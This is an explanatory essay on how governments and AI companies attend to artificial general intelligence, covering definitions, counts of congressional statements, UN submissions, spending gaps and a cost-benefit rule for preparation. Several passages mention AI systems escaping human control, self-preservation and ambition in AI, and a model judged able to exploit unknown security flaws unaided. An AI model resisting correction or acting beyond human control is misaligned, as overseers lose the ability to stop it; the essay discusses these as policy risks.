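# Government and company attention to artificial general intelligence, and how policymakers should prepare

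## What AGI means and what counts as paying attention to it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across the full range of cognitive tasks. Several companies say they are trying to build it. Since at least 2021, some researchers and advocates have complained that governments take the prospect far less seriously than those companies do. If they are right, governments may be unprepared for AGI, with no good way to tell how close it is, few rules that would apply to it and no plan for an emergency. Judging the complaint requires clear definitions, because people use "AGI" to mean different things and seldom say what a government would have to do to count as paying attention to it.

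*Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), a report by the White House's National Science and Technology Council, defined "General AI" as a notional future system whose behaviour would be "at least as advanced as a person across the full range of cognitive tasks". Narrow AI, by contrast, handles one kind of task, such as playing a strategy game, translating text or recognising images. The council saw "a broad chasm" between the two because each narrow application seemed to need its own methods, and decades of attempts to extend narrow solutions into a general system had made little headway. It expected General AI to be at least decades away and advised that concerns about even more intelligent machines should have little effect on current policy.

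Such machines are usually called superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field. The 2016 officials knew the argument that an AI able to design better AI could set off a run of improvements and leave people far behind. They thought it equally plausible that machine intelligence would keep rising gradually after passing the human level. Politicians have since adopted the word and changed its meaning slightly. In September 2026, Vermont senator Bernie Sanders defined superintelligence as a mind smarter than any human that can also operate "beyond our control", according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*. By that definition, a system that outthinks everyone but still shuts down on command would not be superintelligence.

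### Models that are neither narrow nor general

The term AGI predates the government's definition of it. The physicist Mark Gubrud used it in a 1997 paper for systems that could replace human intelligence in essentially any operation that needs it. Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, came up with the term independently in 2001, according to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026). No such system existed at either time, so nobody had to decide whether a particular product qualified.

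Large language models made that decision necessary. Developers train them to predict the next word in a text, yet the resulting models can draft contracts, write software and answer questions about chemistry. Under the 2016 view, one method should not have produced such a wide range of abilities. Musser's September 2026 article, *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, quotes Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a Google vice president, who holds that AGI arrived when machines mastered language. The argument separates how broad a system is from how good it is, which the 2016 definition combined. By that distinction, the first large language models were general even though they were barely articulate, whereas a pocket calculator is superhuman only at a narrow task. Joscha Bach, one of the researchers who took up AGI early, disagrees and thinks a truly intelligent system would learn better than people do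 from far less reading, whereas current models train on the entire internet.

Researchers call the abilities of today's models "jagged", because a model can be excellent at one task and poor at another that looks easier. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) tried to measure this by comparing models with a well-educated adult on ten broad abilities taken from the psychology of human intelligence, such as reasoning, working memory and visual processing. Each ability counts for 10% of the total. GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27%, and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%. Both models are now old, but GPT-5's results still illustrate the unevenness, with full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, and zero for storing new long-term memories. Because the abilities are weighted equally, a system that was perfect at nine of them but couldn't retain anything new would score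 90%, which sounds close to AGI even though the system would lack an ability that most jobs require.

Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind propose scoring a system separately on ten faculties instead of giving it a single total. They would give the same tasks to the system and to a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education, then record where the system falls among the human scores on each faculty. They expect that a system below the human median on even one faculty would struggle in at least some real situations. So far this is a plan, and the profiles they print are of hypothetical systems. They say that good tests are scarce for learning, attention, social cognition and metacognition (a system's knowledge of its own thinking). They also say that policymakers find it hard to write effective rules without a clear way to measure progress.

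By the autumn of 2026 the strongest models could operate a computer much as an office worker does and write mathematical proofs that another program can check. Forlini's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September, scored 98.6% on ARC-AGI-3, a test of reasoning in unfamiliar situations, up from 7.8% for the company's previous best model. OpenAI also judged that Astra might be able to find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. But AI abilities are still uneven. According to Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), a column on a Chinese technology site, Astra can work unaided for 12 hours at a 50% success rate, but for only 70 minutes at 80%. The column also describes an AI left to run a small shop in San Francisco, which fell behind on the rent, approved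 staff leave indiscriminately and lost $62,000 in four months.

Models like these are not narrow AI, but they do not match people at everything, so they are not General AI in the 2016 sense either. The EU's AI Act has a category for models in between, the "general-purpose AI model", which the European Commission explains as a model that "displays significant generality" and competently performs a wide range of distinct tasks. The definition does not compare models with human ability, so a regulator can apply it without settling whether AGI has arrived.

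### The companies that aim for AGI

OpenAI is the most explicit about pursuing AGI. Its charter commits the company to "attempt to directly build safe and beneficial AGI", and defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Unlike the cognitive tests above, this definition measures economic output, so a system might meet it while lacking some ordinary human ability that few employers pay for. Google DeepMind is a little more reserved. It writes that AI, "and ultimately" AGI, could drive one of the greatest transformations in history, but describes its own job as building the next generation of AI systems safely and responsibly.

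The evidence here on the other companies comes from outside observers. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, told a US Senate subcommittee in September 2024 that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were "treating building AGI as an entirely serious goal". Daniel Colson, who runs the AI Policy Institute, which has polled Americans about AGI, added Elon Musk's xAI and Ilya Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence to the list that autumn.

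In September 2026 one of these companies, OpenAI, came close to announcing that it had reached AGI. Its president, Greg Brockman, was asked at a press briefing whether Astra could mark the arrival of AGI, and answered "I think it might be about this model" (Fried, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026). *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Brockman going further ("I think we're there") while leaving readers to decide for themselves. Reporters then asked whether this was a formal declaration. Brockman replied that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract, referring to OpenAI's earlier agreement with Microsoft, and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept" (Siegler, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, 2026).

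Siegler thinks AGI has become a marketing term. This view has some merit, since OpenAI gained publicity from the remark without taking on any obligation. Huxiu's columnist argues that AGI is not here because the debate would have ended if anyone had really crossed the threshold. This is less convincing. Agüera y Arcas declared AGI already present in 2023 and Bach denies it in 2026, but they disagree because they hold machines to different standards, so better models would not necessarily settle the matter. Even OpenAI's definition is reported inconsistently. Forlini gives it as doing all economically valuable work at least as well as people, and Constantin as being generally smarter than humans, while the charter refers to "most" economically valuable work. A law that relied on the term without defining it would be open to the same disagreements.

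### The complaint that governments do not seem to mind

In December 2021, when GPT-3 was the best-known language model, Ozzie Gooen posted a question titled *Why don't governments seem to mind* on a forum for effective altruists, people who try to work out how to do the most good. Gooen (2021) observed that several technology companies openly claimed to be working on AGI, yet officials treated them like any other exciting AI business. Gooen wrote that people would notice if a company announced it was building a private nuclear arsenal, but that AGI was met with "crickets". Gooen, who admitted to being no expert on government, assumed that officials saw the companies' claims as overconfident marketing. When the post reached Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, most commenters also dismissed the companies' claims, calling AGI a pipe dream.

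Less than three years later, Colson made a similar complaint in TIME. *Silicon Valley Takes Artificial General Intelligence Seriously* (2024) said that policymakers in Washington had "mostly dismissed AGI" as hype or a loose metaphor, and that the United States had almost no regulatory oversight of the companies racing to build it. Colson gave no count of speeches or bills to support "mostly", and the essay includes evidence that attitudes were already changing. At the hearing where Toner testified, Senator Richard Blumenthal, the subcommittee's chair, said that AGI was "very far from science fiction" and mentioned predictions that it was one to three years away. Colson thought the hearing might have gotten policymakers' attention where earlier talk had not.

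Both statements describe the time when they were made, and neither is evidence about governments in late 2026. One of Gooen's readers, Peter Wildeford, asked what it would look like if the US government did care about AGI. Gooen listed politicians talking about AGI in public, intelligence officers attending AGI conferences and asking many questions, agencies writing detailed reports on possible scenarios, government bodies hiring people who know the field, and early legislation that names the issue. These activities fall fairly naturally into four senses of "attention".

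Mention means what politicians and officials say in public. On the day OpenAI released Astra, for example, Sanders announced legislation to ban superintelligence permanently and pause advanced AI development immediately. Axios called him the first prominent American politician to propose an outright ban. The bill's full text was not yet public, and nobody knew how much support it would get.

Understanding is what officials know about the systems, including how accurate the companies' claims are. The UK government sought this when it commissioned the International AI Safety Report, a review of research on the capabilities and risks of general-purpose AI. The 2026 edition described both gold-medal performance in the mathematics olympiad and failures at seemingly simple tasks, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*. An official who had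 read it would be harder to mislead into overestimating or underestimating what the systems can do.

Resources are the people and money a government assigns to the subject. The same review depends on such resources because its secretariat is housed in the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, according to IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*. A government that commissions a report without giving anyone the job of producing the next one has committed few resources.

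Action means rules or decisions that change what companies must do. Under the EU's AI Act, for example, developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks have to evaluate the models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity.

A government can do well on one of these and badly on another. In 2016, American officials held five public workshops, drew 161 written responses, defined General AI with some care and then recommended almost no action on it. This was a considered judgement rather than inattention. Ten years later, American politicians were saying much more about AGI than the government was doing about it. On the day a senator was demanding a ban, the only federal check on Astra that its makers described was a review under a voluntary framework. Forlini reports that the framework's details were not public, and Constantin reports that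 it expressly disclaims any power of advance clearance.

The EU is nearly the opposite case. Its duties bind companies, but the legal definition behind them doesn't use the concept of AGI, so searching European law for the term would miss much of what the EU has done. Still, the list of duties alone might make the EU's coverage look broader than it is, because the definition excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are put on the market (Bundesnetzagentur's *General-purpose AI models* gives the full text). Constantin adds that the Commission can evaluate a model only once it is on sale. A company could therefore build something close to AGI and run it internally for a while before those powers applied.

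Outsiders can also see some kinds of attention much better than others. Speeches and statutes are public, but what officials understand may not be. David Manheim argued in reply to Gooen that a defence or intelligence agency that notices something about a domestic company often has no authority to respond in public. Its silence is therefore weak evidence that nobody there is watching.

These distinctions help reconcile two opposite complaints about policymakers. Colson accused Washington of dismissing AGI. Five months later, Salvaggio (2025), in *Most Researchers Do Not Believe AGI Is Imminent*, complained that policymakers were behaving as though it were about to arrive. Both can be right about the same government if it talks about AGI and courts the companies building it while writing hardly any rules for them.

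## How much attention governments and companies give AGI

Researchers, journalists and campaigners have tried to measure how much attention governments give AGI, mostly by counting words in laws, speeches and consultation papers, which anyone can search. The counts suggest that officials often write and talk about AI but seldom about AGI, although many more American politicians were discussing extreme risks from AI by the autumn of 2026. Mentions are the easiest of the four kinds of attention to count, but a politician can mention AGI without understanding it, funding work on it or voting for a law.

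### Policy documents

*AI Policies towards the AGI Challenge* (Koundouri, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2025) examined official AI documents from the EU and 11 countries, including the United States, China, the UK, India and Russia, along with texts from international bodies such as UNESCO and the African Union. It concluded that none of the countries' documents addressed AGI.

It is unclear how they established this. Their published count covers ten keywords, including "risk", "safe", "privacy" and "ethic", but not AGI. It gives each word's share of the text. "Risk", for example, makes up 0.885% of the words in the EU's AI Act but only 0.046% of those in the Chinese documents. The researchers write in their conclusions that the term AGI appears in none of the laws they examined, but they describe no search for it. They also read the documents to compare them, so they may well have noticed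 its absence that way. Even so, readers can't tell whether they would have counted a passage about "general AI", "strong AI" or "human-level AI". They acknowledge that AGI has no consistent definition and that this makes it hard to judge whether current policies deal with it adequately.

Their choice of documents is a bigger problem. For the United States they used two memos from April 2025, in which the White House budget office told federal agencies how to use and buy AI. Such memos are unlikely to contain views on AGI. The sample left out the White House's 2016 report, which discussed General AI. The Indian documents include an information technology law from 2000, and the Chinese ones include rules for AI weather services. The finding may be correct for these texts, but it does not show that the 11 governments had written nothing about AGI.

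Koundouri and colleagues suggest two explanations for the silence. Lawmakers may think that their existing laws are good enough for AGI, or that special laws will become necessary only once someone has built it. Another possibility is that they never considered the question. We cannot tell from a law's wording which explanation is right. A law can also cover powerful models without mentioning AGI, as the EU's AI Act does.

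The researchers also counted academic papers published since 1980, and found 1,015 on AGI and 1,639 on AI law. Because the legal literature was growing faster, they hoped that institutions would be able to cope. This seems optimistic, since a paper on AI law may be about copyright or driverless cars, and governments can ignore the research.

Several American texts since then have named AGI or superintelligence. In December 2025, Congress passed a defence law that requires the Pentagon to set up an AI Futures Steering Committee, whose work includes AGI. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), a digest of other outlets' news, AI leaders signed a "White House Accord on Super Intelligence" in late September 2026, and President Trump described it as "morally binding". Axios reported that Bernie Sanders announced a bill that month to ban superintelligence. A search of American documents would therefore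 find much more now than it did in May 2025. But the accord is voluntary, Sanders's bill is only a proposal and the defence law instructs the Pentagon, so none of these texts yet obliges developers to do anything.

### Members of Congress

In 2026, at least four people sorted members of the US Congress by what they had said about AI. In January, Roe (2026), in *What Washington Says About AGI*, used AI models to find and score every member's public statements. Around the middle of the year, the journalist Anusha Mathur built a database of statements and bills for NOTUS's *I tried to document how every member of Congress feels about AI*. At about the same time, Segerie (2026), in *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, gave a figure for members who had discussed AGI or loss of control, where people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. Segerie runs CeSIA, a French think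 tank that briefs officials on AI risk. The newest count, from 19 November, is by Amram (2026), in *Where does Congress stand on x-risk?*, where "x-risk" means existential risk, such as the risk of human extinction.

| Source | Date in 2026 | Whom it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roe | January | Members whose statements take AGI seriously | About 20 |
| NOTUS | Mid-year | Members with enough on record about AI in general to classify | 256 |
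| Segerie | Mid-year | Members who have publicly discussed AGI or loss of control | 40 |
| Amram | November | Members of the next Congress whose statements take catastrophic risk seriously | 42 senators and 120 representatives |

Congress has 535 voting members, so Roe's 20 or so were about 4% of them. To find them, Roe had Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5 search the web for each member's statements on AI. An OpenAI model, GPT-4o, then scored members on how seriously they took AGI, how worried they were about a danger to all of humanity, and how much they saw AI as a contest with China. The exercise cost a few hundred dollars. Roe checked many of the quotations, found very few errors and thought the scores reasonable, but warned that scores from a language model are noisy. The cut-off between taking AGI seriously and not doing so is also a matter of judgement.

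The 21 members Roe named were ten Democrats, ten Republicans and one independent, Sanders. Interest in AGI was therefore bipartisan in January, though most of the members who worried most about humanity's survival were Democrats. Seven of the 21, six of them Republicans, cared about AGI mainly or only because they feared losing a race against China. These seven count as attentive to AGI, but they might well oppose the rules that Colson and other critics want, because those rules could slow American AI development.

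At a House hearing in June 2025, for example, Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi, one of Roe's 21, played a clip from *The Matrix* and told colleagues that its rogue army of machines was a form of AGI (U.S. Congress, 2025). He defined AGI as AI that "meets or exceeds human capabilities" and can act without human intervention, then warned that China was making an all-out push to dominate it. His definition is close to the one researchers use, except that theirs does not require AGI to act alone. It is hard to judge from the film clip how well he understands real AI systems. Other members plainly know more. Representative Bill Foster applied neural networks to particle physics in the 1990s, and Representative Don Beyer is studying for a master's degree in machine learning.

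Claude could not find any substantial statement on AI from 151 members of Congress, or 28%. The number of members who appear silent depends on who is searching and what they need. NOTUS wanted enough material to label each member critical of AI, positive or mixed, and could not classify about 280, some of whom had presumably said something too vague to label. Neither figure is about AGI, and a member with a long record on AI may never have mentioned AGI.

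Segerie's 40 members make up about 7% of Congress. The number appears to come from a tracker kept by AIPN, an American advocacy group. Segerie adds that it has risen from "a handful" in early 2023 and doubles roughly every 5.5 months, but these figures are inconsistent. At that rate, five members in early 2023 would have become nearly 900 by mid-2026, about 41 months later. Growth from five to 40 over that period implies a doubling time of about 14 months, and even growth from a single member to 40 implies nearly eight. The faster rate might still describe a recent period, if the count barely changed until early 2025 and then doubled three times in the remaining 16 or 17 months. Segerie concedes that the trend is less solid than the best-known trends in AI capabilities.

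Segerie also sorts the 40 policymakers into levels of commitment. Those at the lowest level only know that serious people see a big problem, while those at the highest push for safety even when it hurts them personally. Segerie puts most of them on the bottom two levels and only about three at the top, namely Sanders and Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal. Hawley and Blumenthal introduced a bill that would require developers to submit their most advanced systems to testing for loss of control before release. These placements are one advocate's opinion, but they are a reminder that a simple count includes policymakers who made a passing remark alongside those who introduced a bill, without distinguishing between them.

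Amram's total of 162 is four times Segerie's, but this doesn't show that attention to AGI quadrupled between the summer and November. Amram counted members of the next Congress, including people who had just won their seats, and asked about catastrophic risk, which is a broader subject than AGI. A senator might fear that terrorists will use AI to design a virus without believing that machines will ever match people at everything. Amram quotes Senator Chris Van Hollen, who gets the top grade, as saying that "Frontier AI models pose risks for all of humanity today", a statement about models that already exist. Amram had Claude do the grading, then checked the grades of nearly every senator but fewer of those in the House, so the figure of 42 senators is more reliable than the House figure.

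Still, some of the increase is probably real. Solender (2026) reported in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* that many members of Congress were alarmed in September when Anthropic insiders warned that AI could end humanity. LaCasse (2026) described in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* proposals from both parties amid growing concern that developers were losing control of their models. A proper test of how much changed would apply Roe's method, with the same scoring instructions, to the same members before and after September.

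All four counts rely wholly or largely on what politicians say in public, which may differ from what they believe and how they vote. A reader of Roe's post who works in policy warned that some politicians who speak well about an issue oppose every bill that addresses it, because they can always use a bill's imperfections as an excuse. Mathur found that members can also change what they say once they know that someone is counting. When NOTUS asked members whether they agreed with their labels, anxious press officers called to say that "critical" was too simple, and about a dozen Democrats ended up in another category. One of them, Representative Dave Min, had earlier warned that AI could lead to "a revolution on our hands", but replied to Mathur with a statement that also praised its exciting innovations.

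Newsweek has since tried to include behaviour, with a scorecard that places every member between "AI Skeptic" and "AI Booster" based on votes and sponsored bills as well as statements, according to *Media Monitor*. This is an improvement, but the scale measures whether members like AI, not whether they expect AGI, since a booster could think AGI is two years away or dismiss it as nonsense.

Congress has passed little that concerns AGI. By mid-2026 its most prominent AI law was the Take It Down Act, which prohibits publishing intimate images, including AI-generated ones, without the subject's consent. The House passed it by 409 votes to 2. In September some House Democrats asked Speaker Mike Johnson to delay the coming recess until members had passed AI safeguards. *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (CBS News, 2026) describes the lack of progress at that point.

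### International bodies

There is less evidence from outside the United States. The largest count is again Segerie's, for which CeSIA searched the 1,534 written submissions to the UN Global Dialogue, a forum on governing AI. "Cyber" appeared in 518 of them (34%), but only 32 discussed biological risks, 15 used "superintelligence", 15 used "artificial general intelligence" and one mentioned "takeover".

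Segerie matched exact strings of letters, so the search for the full phrase would have missed submissions that only used the abbreviation "AGI" or that described machines escaping human control in other words. A reader therefore had an AI model check every submission for the idea instead of the word, and it found that 108, or 7%, raised loss of control or something similar. Segerie accepted that the search for "takeover" had been too narrow, but replied that loss of control is a broader worry than human extinction. Segerie then used a model to reread the 64 submissions that CeSIA had tagged as being about AI pursuing its own goals, and found that about nine discussed extinction, permanent disempowerment or an uncontrollable superintelligence. So between well under 1% and 7% of submissions take extreme risks seriously, depending on how extreme the risk has to be. Both figures are far below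 the 34% for cyber, though that search would have picked up any passing reference to cybersecurity.

These submissions came mostly from outside government, many of them from civil society groups, although some public bodies also took part, including South Korea's AI safety institute. The count therefore shows what interested outsiders chose to raise with the UN, and reveals little about what diplomats or member states think. Some contributors may also have deliberately left out their main worry. Segerie describes a joint submission to an international consultation by about ten organisations, most of which had signed a public call for limits on AI. They named no specific risk because they feared officials would stop reading. CeSIA refused to sign it and sent its own. More than 200 submissions to the Global Dialogue did include calls for "red lines", meaning things that AI developers must never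 do, and such limits could apply to AGI whether or not anyone used the term.

At the latest G7 meeting, child safety was the AI risk given the most priority, according to Segerie. The ministers' declaration covered cyberattacks and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons but left out loss of control. Segerie also estimates that at least a third of the policymakers Segerie has met at international forums do not know that serious people see a big problem. The estimate is not based on a list or questionnaire, and Segerie has an open interest in the answer, since CeSIA's work is to hold such conversations. Still, it is one of the few attempts to gauge what officials understand, and it includes people outside Washington, whom the Congress counts cannot cover.

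### Companies

Most large American companies mention AI when they discuss their results with investors. Butters (2026), in *Highest Number of S&P 500 Earnings Calls Citing "AI"*, searched the transcripts of these calls and found that "AI" came up on 337 of 498 (68%) between 15 March and 11 June 2026. This was a ten-year record, though only three calls above the previous quarter's figure, and about double the five-year average of 164. Among information technology companies, 97% mentioned AI, as did 92% of financial companies.

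Comparing the 68% with the 4% of Congress that took AGI seriously in January doesn't show that business is far ahead of government, because Butters counted "AI", not AGI. A bank that uses AI to detect fraud counts as much as a company trying to build a machine that can do everything a person can. A fairer comparison is with the share of politicians who have said something about AI in general. Roe's search found substantial statements on AI from about 72% of members of Congress, which is slightly higher. These figures aren't strictly comparable either, because Roe looked at everything a member had said and Butters looked at a single quarter, but they give no reason to think that business as a whole pays more attention to AI than Congress does.

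Attention to AGI seems concentrated among a few developers. Of the five companies that observers named in 2024 as serious about building it, only Google's parent company was among the established members of the S&P 500, so the earnings calls largely miss the companies that matter most. Counting mentions of "AGI" on the same calls would help show whether the idea has spread to the developers' customers and investors.

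A 2017 survey by Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, an American think tank, used published information to identify 45 AGI projects in 30 countries, most of them belonging to companies or universities. An update in 2020 by McKenna Fitzgerald, Aaron Boddy and Baum found 72 active projects in 37 countries. Many were small, so the number of projects is a poor measure of how much effort went into AGI, and the surveys would have missed any secret military programme.

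By the broad definition of AGI in Baum's 2017 survey, European governments as well as companies were already funding large AGI projects. The three largest projects in the survey were DeepMind, OpenAI and the Human Brain Project, a European research programme that simulated parts of the brain. The EU was paying for much of that programme, though its purpose was brain research and few officials would have described it as AGI.

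Developers can want to build AGI without preparing for it. SaferAI, a non-profit organisation, rates how well companies manage the risks of their models. The best score that Segerie cites is 35%, for Anthropic, and a company that combined the industry's best practices would still reach only 59%. These scores depend on SaferAI's own standard, and another organisation might be more generous. But critics who say that governments neglect AGI usually mean its dangers, and by that measure the companies' lead over governments is smaller than their public ambitions suggest.

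### Money, staff and access

The gap is much clearer in spending. The UK put £100 million into the taskforce it set up in 2023, which later became the AI Security Institute. In 2024 Congress made up to $10 million available for the American equivalent, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The EU's AI Office, which enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, had more than 125 staff in 2025. The research group Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI alone spent about $7 billion on computing in 2024, about 700 times the American institute's allotment. These figures are from the institutes' early years, so they show the rough scale of the gap but not the current ratio.

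OpenAI has to spend more than a public institute because it trains its models and runs them for hundreds of millions of users, whereas the institute only has to test them. Some of OpenAI's spending goes to products that have little to do with AGI, and the EU's staff spend much of their time on other parts of the law. The difference in spending still matters for hiring, because a company with billions of dollars can easily outbid a government for the few specialists who know how to evaluate the most capable models.

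Companies also get most of the time that officials spend in meetings about AI. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, counted 97 meetings about AI that senior European Commission officials held in 2023. Segerie reports that 84 of these were with industry, 12 with civil society groups and one with academics. Google alone had ten. The Commission was negotiating the AI Act that year, so frequent contact with the companies it would regulate is unsurprising. The meetings gave officials plenty of opportunities to ask developers about AGI, but the count doesn't show whether they did.

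Few people are available to give officials a different view. Segerie estimates that about 500 people, in roughly 45 organisations, work on non-technical AI safety governance, and says that fewer than five of the main AI safety organisations spend any time on the UN. In the United States, the field has about 3.6 researchers for every advocate. By contrast, more than 3,900 non-governmental organisations have observer status at the UN's climate negotiations. Segerie admits that the comparison is loose, because the climate observers include industry groups and the climate movement is more than 50 years old.

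Even politicians who are worried about AGI have asked for small sums. Representative Brad Sherman, who is on Roe's list, has proposed research into ways of detecting and preventing self-awareness, ambition and self-preservation in AI systems. In his office's text on the bill, *AI Research and Threat Assessment Act*, he compares the arrival of a new intelligence to our ancestors' meeting with the Neanderthals, which went badly for the Neanderthals. He points out that the United States is spending trillions of dollars to defend itself against China and Russia, and argues that it should start spending "a few million" to defend itself against AI.

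## Why governments and AI companies weigh AGI differently

Representative Sherman's argument for spending "a few million" dollars on dangerous AI was a rough cost-benefit comparison: the sum is tiny next to what could go wrong. A simple rule makes the comparison explicit. A government should prepare for AGI now if

p × L × r > C

Here p is the chance that AGI arrives before the government is ready, L is the loss if it does, r is the share of that loss that preparation would avert, and C is the cost of preparing. Most of the public argument is about p, but governments and companies could agree on p and still make different decisions because they count different gains and losses.

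### One probability, three answers

Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 10% chance that AGI arrives within ten years and the government is unprepared. The loss would be $500 billion, and preparing would cost $4 billion and avert a fifth of that loss. The expected benefit of preparing is 0.10 × $500 billion × 0.20 = $10 billion, which exceeds the cost, so the government should prepare. The break-even probability is the cost divided by the loss that preparation would avert, or $4 billion ÷ $100 billion = 4%. A doubter who puts the chance at 5% and an enthusiast who puts it at 50% should therefore both support the spending.

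Suppose an official has three years left in office and counts only the benefits that arrive in that time. If 2 of the 10 percentage points fall within those years, the expected benefit is $2 billion. The full $4 billion still comes out of this official's budget, so the official waits.

This problem may persist even as AGI gets closer. If 6 percentage points fell within the term, the benefit would be $6 billion, which is enough to justify preparing. But a late start might cut the share of the loss averted from a fifth to a twentieth, leaving a benefit of only $1.5 billion. Successive officials could go from thinking it too early to prepare to thinking it too late, without any of them ever finding it worthwhile. *Radical Optionality*, a paper about AI that would change the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did, also argues for starting early, because governments need years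 to build the institutions that could govern such AI.

A company must decide whether to build AGI and whether to slow down for safety. Suppose that building AGI first would be worth $1 trillion to the company, and that it has a 25% chance of being first if AGI arrives. Its expected gain is 0.10 × 0.25 × $1 trillion = $25 billion, which could justify a huge research budget even though AGI probably won't arrive within the ten years. Suppose also that careful preparation would slow the company down and cut its chance of being first to 15%, at an expected cost of $10 billion. If AGI went badly, the company would bear $50 billion of the loss and other people would bear the rest, so preparation would save the company only 0.10 × $50 billion × 0.20 = $1 billion.

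| Who decides | What they count | Expected benefit of preparing | Cost of preparing | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A government acting for the public | The whole loss over ten years | $10 billion | $4 billion | Prepare |
| An official with three years left | Losses averted during the term | $2 billion | $4 billion | Wait |
| A company in a race | Its own share of the loss | $1 billion | $10 billion | Keep racing |

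All three accept the same 10%. The official's decision is a mistake from the public's point of view, though it may suit the official's career. The company pays far more attention to AGI than the official does, but it doesn't prepare either.

Real companies are under similar pressures. Kolt (2024), in an American law review, observes that competition pushes the leading AI labs to build the best-performing systems regardless of the consequences for society, and that the labs are unlikely to bear the social cost of any harm. Anthony Aguirre, head of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI, told a Canadian parliamentary committee in February 2026 that the heads of two AI companies had recently said in Davos that they would like to slow down. He said they felt unable to because their rivals would keep going.

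David Krueger, a machine learning professor at the Université de Montréal, told the committee that companies also want to make a great deal of money, and that some people in the industry want AI to replace humanity (openparliament.ca, *Evidence of meeting #25 for Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics*). Blaming the race is convenient for an executive who doesn't want to change anything, but it could also be sincere, because the company in the example would lose $9 billion by slowing down alone.

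### Objections to the rule

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject this sort of calculation altogether. *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) argues that nobody has a sound basis for estimating p. An insurer can price a car policy from past accidents, and a poker player can work out the odds from the deck. Forecasters of AI catastrophes have neither a record of similar events nor a precise model, so they rely on personal judgement, and their estimates often differ by orders of magnitude.

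p is a guess, but a government can't avoid guessing by refusing to estimate it. If it does nothing, it acts as though p were below the break-even point. Judging whether p is above or below 4% is also easier than estimating it exactly, so two officials with very different estimates may still agree on which side of 4% it falls.

Their objection to r, that a policy may do harm as well as good, is harder to answer. If governments allow only a few companies to build powerful AI, for example, they make those companies easier to watch, but they also concentrate power and leave everyone exposed when one widely used model fails. If such a policy increased the loss, r would be negative, and a higher chance of AGI would be a reason against it. A review on the legal site Jotwell takes them to mean that anything governments do today to prepare for superintelligence would be mistargeted, which would make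 r close to zero. This is plausible for detailed rules about machines that nobody has built, and it is one reason to fear locking such rules in early. It is much less plausible for general expertise, because an official who has learned how to test today's models would probably still be useful if the next ones worked differently.

Narayanan and Kapoor also object to some effects of extraordinary government measures in a further essay, written in 2026, which the Berkman Klein Center introduced under the title *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* Stephen Downes, a blogger who disagrees with the essay, summarises three complaints: such measures restrict people because of harms that have not happened, limit the liberty of people who are not directly responsible, and bypass the normal processes of government. These non-financial drawbacks apply far more to a ban or a licensing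 scheme than to hiring people who understand AI.

The simple rule is also too strict in one respect, because it ignores benefits that preparation could bring even if AGI never arrives. If B is the value of those benefits, the government should prepare when p × L × r + B > C. If the $4 billion programme also saved $3 billion by catching faults in ordinary AI systems, the break-even probability would fall from 4% to 1%. If B exceeded C, the programme would be a no-regret measure, worth adopting whatever the official thought about AGI, provided it did no harm if AGI came. Narayanan and Kapoor support several policies on roughly these grounds, including early warning systems, compulsory reporting of AI incidents, protection for whistleblowers and more technical expertise in government.

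### What officials know and whom they believe

Governments may also underestimate p because they know less than the companies do. When the Canadian committee asked how government could match the companies' technical competence, Krueger said it would be very difficult (openparliament.ca). Companies can pay much higher salaries because investors expect AGI to make trillions of dollars. They also now release very little of their research. Perhaps five years earlier they published most of it, so outsiders broadly understood how the most advanced systems worked and could check them for safety. Krueger said that no law requires independent oversight.

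Krueger wanted independent experts to see how companies train their models, what data they use and how they monitor customers, because testing a finished model reveals only part of this. Aguirre said that governments struggle to build the capacity to test AI when no rule requires testing, and find it daunting to write such a rule without that capacity. Both are campaigners, and Krueger wants to close the factories that make advanced AI chips, but a government could accept their account of the problem without accepting that remedy.

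It is reasonable for a government to discount claims it cannot check, but it may be a mistake for it to remain unable to check them. In November 2026, for example, OpenAI announced how often its AI agents complete its own researchers' tasks. OpenAI chose which figures to publish, and outsiders had no comparable source for them.

Officials also have to decide whether a company's warning is sincere. Luc Thériault, a member of the Canadian committee, asked how to regard companies that call their own technology dangerous yet keep building it. Krueger said it was "demonstrably false" that talk of extinction is a corporate publicity stunt, because researchers had worried about extinction for decades before OpenAI or Anthropic existed. But Krueger conceded that executives may sometimes exaggerate the danger to promote their products. Warnings from people who don't profit from AI are therefore better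 evidence, and officials would be wrong to dismiss those as marketing too.

For a long time officials heard few such warnings. Krueger told the committee that the risk of human extinction was taboo for most of his time in the field, and that researchers feared for their careers if they raised it. Some advisers still hold back for tactical reasons, like the organisations that named no specific risk in their joint submission to an international consultation. An adviser's silence is much harder for a sceptical official to correct for than a company's exaggeration, because the official doesn't know that anything is missing. The official may then reason well from misleading evidence, and the advisers are partly to blame.

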